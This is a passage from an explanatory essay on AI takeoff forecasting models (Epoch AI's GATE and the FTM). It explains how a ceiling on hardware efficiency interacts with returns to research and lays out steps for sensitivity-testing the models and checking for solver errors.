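High returns therefore make the ceiling more important in a short takeoff, because with low returns chips don't get close enough to the ceiling for its height to matter. A sensitivity test that changes the ceiling but keeps returns at a low default will miss this effect.

The time it takes to replace old chips somewhat reduces the ceiling's effect, because better hardware helps only once someone buys it. The FTM also has an optional delay between designing a chip and starting to manufacture it. A ceiling that holds back new chips therefore holds back the total stock of computation less at first.

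In the fast example from GATE's formula, after three years at ten times the initial rate, the ceiling has lowered the efficiency of new chips by 1.0 orders of magnitude. If companies spend the same amount every year and chips wear out at GATE's default rate, the stock of computation is only 0.8 orders of magnitude lower than without the ceiling. If spending grew rapidly, the two figures would be closer, because new chips would make up more of the stock.

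### How to test a model

A proper test would first vary the ceiling's value, then the rule for how the ceiling takes effect, and finally both together with the training requirement.

1. **Change only the value.** Run the model with ceilings of 1e21, 1e22, 1e23, 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP per year per dollar. In a Monte Carlo analysis, use the same random draws of the other inputs each time. Even with 10,000 runs, chance alone can move a median of 2.9 years by nearly a tenth of a year, which could hide a small effect if the draws differ.
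2. **Change only the rule.** Compare GATE's gradual ceiling with a smooth limit that acts late and with a hard cap. Each time, refit the model to past hardware progress so that it doesn't count the same slowdown twice. GATE's online version has no control for the rule, so this means changing the equations.
3. **Change both with the training requirement.** Repeat the runs with requirements such as 1e30, 1e33, 1e36 and 1e39 FLOP. Five ceilings, three rules and four requirements make 60 combinations. If there is time for more, vary the algorithmic ceiling and the returns to hardware research next.
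4. **Record more than the length of takeoff.** Note when AI reaches 20%, 50% and 100% of tasks, and how much hardware headroom remains at each point. Report separately the share of runs that never start a takeoff and the share that start one but don't finish. Unfinished takeoffs should count as longer than the finished ones when calculating the median.

How much chips can still improve at full automation shows why changing the ceiling did or didn't change the result. If four of their five orders of magnitude of improvement remain, the ceiling was too far away to matter much. If almost none remains, the forecast depends heavily on the ceiling, even if a small change in its height happens to make little difference.

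GATE needs an additional check because Epoch AI warns that its results may contain optimisation errors, which occur when the solver fails to find the planner's best investment path. Epoch suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results change a lot. For example, raising the ceiling from 1e23 to 1.1e23 should improve chips by only about 1.5% after three years at ten times the initial rate. If the date of full automation moves by several years, the solver is a more likely cause than the ceiling. A large jump could still be real if the original settings were just short of what full automation requires, so it is worth doing the reachability calculation before attributing it to the solver.

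These steps test how a model behaves but can't show whether it is realistic. The FTM's reviewer is more worried about realism, because the model makes many assumptions about the form of its equations and any of them could be badly wrong. The reviewer suggests, among other things, starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicts the next ten years. That would be a useful test of the model's general pace but a weak test of its ceiling. Under GATE's rule, the approaching limit would have slowed hardware progress by only about 18% over that decade, and modest errors in the estimates of research spending could easily hide a slowdown that small.
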